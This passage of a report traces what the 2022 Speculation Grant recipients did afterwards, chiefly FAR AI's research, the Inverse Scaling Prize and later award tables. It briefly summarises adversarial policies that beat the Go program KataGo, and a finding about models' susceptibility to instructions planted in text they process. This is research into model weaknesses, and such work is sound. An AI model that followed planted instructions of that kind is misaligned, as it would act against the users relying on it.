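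## What the recipients did afterwards

The 2022 Speculation Grants were all for general support, which a recipient can spend on anything from salaries to rent, and many of the larger recipients also had other funders. This makes it hard to trace a particular result to a particular grant. The Language Model Safety Fund is the best candidate for tracing because it received more than any other organization on SFF's list and its researchers named their funders in several published papers.

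### From the Language Model Safety Fund to FAR AI

Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists a $425,800 grant to the Language Model Safety Fund. The researcher Ethan Perez planned to hire and supervise four engineers to work on misalignment in language models, meaning behavior that conflicts with what people want from them. Open Philanthropy, which advised the couple on their giving, lists a grant with the same amount and description but names the recipient as the Fund for Alignment Research, so the two names clearly refer to one project.

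That project became FAR AI, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. A job advertisement on FAR AI's website, *Operations Manager* (2022), describes the Fund for Alignment Research as a project of the Players Philanthropy Fund, the charity through which SFF had paid the Language Model Safety Fund. In the second half of 2022, the S-Process recommended another $524,000 for the Fund for Alignment Research, and SFF lists FAR AI, Inc. as the receiving charity.

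By July 2022 the organization was broader than Perez's original plan. Its launch announcement, *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research*, names Perez, Adam Gleave, Scott Emmons and Claudia Shi as the organization's leaders. The organization had six full-time-equivalent staff and used its general support funding to lend engineers and writers to AI safety researchers free of charge. SFF's money was general support, so it probably helped pay these people, whichever project they worked on.

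Open Philanthropy supported Perez in October 2021, months before SFF made its first Speculation Grants. It mentioned this earlier support, presumably the $425,800, when it recommended a further $463,693 for his projects.

### Training on written feedback

The launch announcement lists a new way to train language models among the organization's first results. Developers often train a model on people's choices between two answers, but a choice does not show what was wrong with the losing answer. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Chan and colleagues (2022) instead wrote comments on the model's answers. The model produced several revised answers, software picked the one that best matched the comment, and the researchers trained the model on that revision. With only 100 comments, a version of GPT-3 learned to summarize text roughly as well as people.

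*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) reported a weaker result from a larger test. Many annotators wrote the comments, and human judges compared the model's summaries of Reddit posts with summaries by people. After training on 5,000 examples, the model won 31.3% of the comparisons. A model trained directly on human summaries won 28.9%, and the OpenAI model that had written the first drafts won 22.5%. With only 100 comments, the new method did worse than that OpenAI model, although it had done better in 2022. The researchers suspect that the comments explain the difference, because in 2022 they wrote the comments themselves and often described what a good summary should include.

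The model matched people, at 50.8%, only when the researchers also had it write 64 summaries of each post and used another model, trained on human preferences, to choose the best. The comments themselves made a modest difference. Judges preferred the revised summary to the original 59.4% of the time when the researchers simply told the model to improve it, and 63.9% of the time when the model also saw a comment.

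The general approach has lasted better than the use of human comments. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* notes that Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a chatbot in much the same way in 2022, but used feedback written by a language model instead of people.

Both papers acknowledge Open Philanthropy's funding for the research, and neither acknowledges SFF. The first appeared in April 2022, so SFF's early grants can't have contributed much to it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, whose lead author Open Philanthropy also supported, appeared in May 2022. It showed that a common way of training models with rewards, which penalizes a model for drifting too far from its original behavior, is mathematically a way of updating prior beliefs on new evidence.

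*Few-shot Adaptation Works with UnpredicTable Data* (2022), which Perez co-wrote, thanks Open Philanthropy as well. Inspired by earlier findings that variety helps models learn, its authors turned tables from the internet into 413,299 small training tasks. But some narrow sources worked better than a varied sample, and the authors could not explain why. A model trained only on tables from Google's support pages improved on 37 of 52 tests, compared with 33 for a model trained on a varied sample.

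### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The organization also launched the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that offered money for tasks on which larger language models perform worse than smaller ones, since larger models generally perform better. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest and its results. Entrants had to submit at least 300 examples of a task. The organizers tested these on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, including private models, so that nobody could win by exploiting the quirks of one public model. They also paid people to check the winning tasks' answers, because a task with a wrong answer key would penalize better models.

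The contest drew 99 entries, of which 11 won third prizes of $5,000. None met the standard for a larger prize, so the organizers paid out $55,000 of the roughly $250,000 on offer. In one winning task, the model had to copy a sentence exactly, including its spelling mistake, and larger models were more likely to correct the mistake. In another, the prompt redefined a common symbol, for example by setting π to 462, and larger models were more likely to ignore the new definition. The researchers think larger models rely more on what they have memorized, even when the prompt contradicts it.

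Most of these failures became less serious in still larger models. Wei, Kim and Tay (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. Results still worsened with size on only four of the 11 tasks. On six, performance fell and then recovered, and on one it simply improved. McKenzie and colleagues also found the opposite pattern. As models grew larger, they first got better at ignoring instructions planted in the text they were processing, then got worse. So results from small models may not show even whether larger ones will do better or worse.

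The general idea has held up better than most of the tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), which cites the prize as a motivation, presents tasks on which models become less accurate when they reason for longer. *Is Capability a Liability?* (May 2026) reported a kind of forecasting at which more capable models do worse, and the problem persisted in the most advanced models tested. On the same outputs, more capable models do better by a standard score for yes-or-no predictions but worse by a score that grades the whole range of probabilities a model gives for an uncertain number, because they commit too strongly to one answer.

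McKenzie and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy, FAR AI and the Players Philanthropy Fund for their support. SFF's money passed through the Players Philanthropy Fund, so some of it may have helped fund the contest. But that charity probably handled the project's other donations too, and the acknowledgements do not show whose money paid for what.

### A weakness in a Go program

In its launch announcement, the organization said new engineers might look for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. A few months later, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reported a way to beat it. Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves. The researchers instead trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, so the opponent learned to exploit KataGo's mistakes without becoming good at Go.

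The researchers' first opponent tricked KataGo into ending games too early. After they blocked this trick, a second opponent learned to capture a large ring of KataGo's stones. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, though training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move. Amateurs could easily beat this opponent, and human experts could learn its method and use it against KataGo.

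The weakness has been hard to fix. It persisted in versions of KataGo trained against the attack, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues reported two more attacks in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). Of the papers described here, theirs has the clearest connection to SFF's money. Three of its authors were FAR AI employees, paid from the organization's unrestricted funds. SFF had recommended $3,555,000 in general support for FAR AI in 2023, so some of their pay very probably came from Tallinn. Another author had what the paper calls a "Light-speed grant", presumably from Lightspeed Grants, whose main funder was also Tallinn. But by 2024 FAR AI had probably long since spent its 2022 Speculation Grants.

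According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR AI secured $30 million in commitments in 2025 and planned to expand from 15 researchers to more than 30. FAR AI names SFF as one of its principal supporters, although SFF's award that year was $919,000, about 3% of the total, and included money that depended on other donations. Gleave is now chief executive, according to *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*. Perez moved to Anthropic, but Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI AI Alignment Research Projects 2024* describes a $2.4 million grant to FAR AI for projects under his mentorship.

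### Later awards from SFF

SFF's later rounds give a rough idea of how new panels judged the other recipients. Five of the 20 organizations on the 2022 list have won S-Process awards since the start of 2023, counting FAR AI as the successor to the Language Model Safety Fund. Three of the six that received early grants in the second half of 2022 have too.

The table separates Tallinn's ordinary awards from the matching pledges that SFF introduced in 2025. According to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, Tallinn pays a pledge only if the organization raises money elsewhere. He might add 50 cents, $1 or $3 to each outside dollar, up to a limit. Moskovitz's money has its own column because he joined the main round as a second funder in 2026.

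| Organization | Tallinn, 2023–2025 | Tallinn, 2026 | Tallinn's matching pledges, 2025–2026 | Moskovitz, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | $4,138,000 | $7,000 | $816,000 | $771,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $3,317,500 | $178,000 | $1,143,000 | $3,011,000 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $700,000 | $149,000 | $445,000 | $1,246,000 |
| Topos Institute | $486,000 | $6,000 | $438,000 | $219,000 |
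| Roman Yampolskiy's research group | $274,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Effective Institutions Project | $230,000 | $133,000 | $694,000 | $1,723,000 |
| Foresight Institute | $226,000 | $769,000 | $293,000 | $51,000 |
| Center for Election Science | $96,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$9,467,500** | **$1,242,000** | **$3,829,000** | **$7,021,000** |

The table lists recommendations, so it leaves out any early grant money above what a panel recommended. It also leaves out $252,000 that the Future of Life Institute was to give the Oxford lab in 2023, and grants from Tallinn's money that SFF's Initiative Committee recommended outside the S-Process in 2024. The committee recommended $1,920,000 for Lightcone, including $200,000 to prototype controls built into AI chips, and $400,000 for Topos, including $300,000 to develop a project called CatColab.

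Several organizations did much better with later panels than with the first. The Recommenders wanted to give the Foresight Institute only $15,000 in 2022, but it won $769,000 from Tallinn in 2026, without conditions. The Oxford lab was recommended for $10,000 in 2022 and $719,000 in 2025, including a matching pledge. The Effective Institutions Project and Yampolskiy's group were missing from the first round's results but won awards later. This is mild evidence that the Speculators had noticed something the first panel undervalued. But the organizations had years to improve, and the panels and Tallinn's priorities also changed.

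In 2026, Moskovitz supplied most of the money for the six organizations still winning awards. FAR AI, for example, won $7,000 in ordinary awards from Tallinn but more than 100 times as much from Moskovitz.

The 2025 results also show how broad each organization's support was. SFF divided the Recommenders into three groups that year and added a simulated Recommender, which used the average of everyone's numbers. FAR AI received $676,000 of its $919,000 through the simulated Recommender, so many Recommenders probably liked it moderately. The Effective Institutions Project and Topos each got about 95% of their money from one three-person group, the "Freedom Track", and could have received very little if three different people had been chosen.

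Convergent Research has won no awards in its own name since 2022, but it now receives money on behalf of other projects. In 2026, Tallinn's two largest ordinary awards in the main round went through it, $2,732,000 for Oath Technologies and $2,049,000 for Atlas Computing. Moskovitz added $970,000 for the two projects. Lightcone now also acts as the receiving charity for several independent researchers.

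1Day Sooner last appeared in the S-Process results in the first half of 2022, and PARPA in the second half, at least under those names. Their absence since then is weak evidence about their work, because an organization can stop applying or find other donors.

### AddisCoder and the least-known recipients

None of the eight education groups on the list has won an S-Process award since 2022. AddisCoder, founded by Berkeley computer science professor Jelani Nelson, received its further $30,000 from the Packard Foundation. Aaronson wrote that Nelson and the other organizers were carrying on despite political conflict in Ethiopia, where a civil war had recently ended.

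SFF probably deserves some indirect credit for the Packard grant, because the foundation's chair, Dave Orr, was a longtime reader of the blog where Aaronson announced his 2022 choices.

Far less is clear about Silent Cry, which received $250,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists "Silent Cry, Inc." as both the recipient and the receiving charity, but gives no address or description. It may be the New York charity of the same name, whose link to Median Group makes the match more likely. Charity Navigator lists that charity as tax-exempt, so SFF could have paid it directly. But the identification is based mostly on the shared name, and only a tax filing or a statement from SFF or the charity could settle it. Charity Navigator lacks the financial data needed to rate the charity.

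Silent Cry has not won an S-Process award since 2022, and neither have Second Foundation and the Cave Exploration Society.
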